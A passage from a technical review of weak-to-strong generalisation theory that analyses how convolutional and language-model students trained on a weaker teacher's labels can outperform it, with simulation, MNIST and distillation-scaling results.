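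With fewer labels, the choice of interpolator can still matter a great deal, and the theorem of Yoshida and colleagues doesn't cover that case. In the example with one label, (0, 4) also fit the label exactly but was far worse than the teacher. The cited experiments suggest that such bad interpolators are rare in real networks, but those experiments used ordinary labels, so they don't show whether what a student learns from weak labels depends on the optimiser.

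### Features that form during weak-to-strong training

In the linear theory, pretraining determines which directions have high variance, and the weak labels don't affect them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* studies a student that starts with small random filters and learns its useful features from the weak labels.

Each input has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given class, but a hard signal can appear as ν or −ν. The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies one filter to every patch and adds the results. Because ν and −ν have opposite effects on its output, the teacher does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. If these inputs make up a fraction $p_h$ of the data, the teacher's error is about $p_h/2$.

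The student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units. Each unit responds only to positive values, so some filters can learn ν while others learn −ν. The student could also copy the teacher exactly, because two ReLU filters with opposite signs reproduce a linear one.

The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, which the teacher labels correctly by recognising the easy one. On inputs with only hard signals, about half the teacher's labels are wrong, so the effects of the correct and wrong labels roughly cancel early in training.

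When weak labels are scarce, the student fits them mostly by memorising the noise patches. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on $m\,p_b^2\|\nu\|^4/(\sigma^4 d)$, the quantity given earlier that separates benign from harmful overfitting. In the benign case, the student's error on hard inputs falls exponentially as this quantity grows. In the harmful case, the theorem guarantees an error of at least $0.12\,p_h$. This is about a quarter of the teacher's error, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out the student doing better than the teacher.

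The paper's simulations cover both sides of the boundary and the case where labels are abundant. The teacher, trained on 5,000 true labels, was 85.1% accurate.

| Weak labels | $m\,p_b^2\|\nu\|^4/(\sigma^4 d)$ | Student's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | ends close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 14 | ends above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | nearly perfect early on, then falls |

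With 20,000 labels, the student learned both signals before it memorised much noise. When it was most accurate, it agreed with the weak labels about as often as the teacher was right, as we would expect if it corrected nearly all the teacher's errors. The theorem on abundant labels proves that such a point in training exists, but it doesn't prove that accuracy falls afterwards.

The paper suggests an explanation for the decline but does not prove it. Once the student has fitted the correctly labelled examples, most of the gradient comes from hard inputs with wrong labels, and fitting these makes the student unlearn the hard signals. If labels are scarce, the student can instead fit the wrong ones by memorising the noise patches in those inputs, which leaves the hard signals intact.

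The simulations don't strictly test the theorems, which require far more dimensions than weak labels. All three runs used 2,000 dimensions, and the second and third had at least that many weak labels. The predicted behaviour still appeared, so the theorems' conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

The paper also tests the pattern on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each input is a pair of digits that are both even or both odd, and the student must predict which. Digits 4 to 9 are dimmed to 2% of their brightness to act as hard signals, and the border of each image is random noise.

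| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, but the evidence for the fall is weak. The paper averaged over five runs, and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs. These networks were trained with Adam, so if the pattern is real, it doesn't depend on plain gradient descent.

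The linear proofs assume that the student's features are independent of the teacher's particular mistakes. That assumption fails for a student like this, because the mistakes help shape its features, usefully at first and harmfully later. One could still describe the trained network by the variances of its final features, but those variances would depend on the weak labels.

### More teacher-labelled text

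Zeinalpour and Najafi cite *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study of language models, as evidence that too many weak labels also eliminate the gain in nonlinear models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues pretrained students on a teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and some students were larger than their teachers.

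With teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters, larger students achieved a lower loss than their teachers when the students' training budget was large enough. When Busbridge and colleagues varied the training data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, this advantage appeared only over a limited range. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

This resembles Zeinalpour and Najafi's model of a teacher and student with the same features, in which the gain shrinks to zero as the student becomes a copy of the teacher. In the other model, a student with about as many labels as features does worse than its teacher, a pattern that Busbridge and colleagues don't report.

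They attribute the end of the curve, as the linear theory does, to the larger student's ability to represent its teacher, but they say this doesn't explain why the student is better in between.

The scaling law in the paper's title doesn't describe the pattern. It has the form

$$L_{\text{student}} = L_{\text{teacher}} + (\text{a positive term}),$$

where the positive term shrinks as the student and its training set grow. According to this formula, the student is always worse than its teacher. The evidence for a rise and fall therefore comes from the training runs themselves. Since the law matches the measured losses to within about 1%, the gains that it misses are probably small.

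The students also violate most of the premises. They started without pretrained features, so they had to learn their features from the teacher's outputs. Most runs with a standard ratio of data to model size used each token only once, and training included weight decay. More data also meant more training steps, as in the first epoch of Burns and colleagues' students, so the curve can't show whether the number of labels or the length of training removed the gain.

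In the linear theory, a student can reduce its squared error by shrinking its outputs, without getting more answers right. A student language model could do the equivalent by correcting an overconfident teacher, but this seems unlikely to explain the gain, because the teachers in this study were already well calibrated. On average, their confidence in their top prediction differed from their accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.
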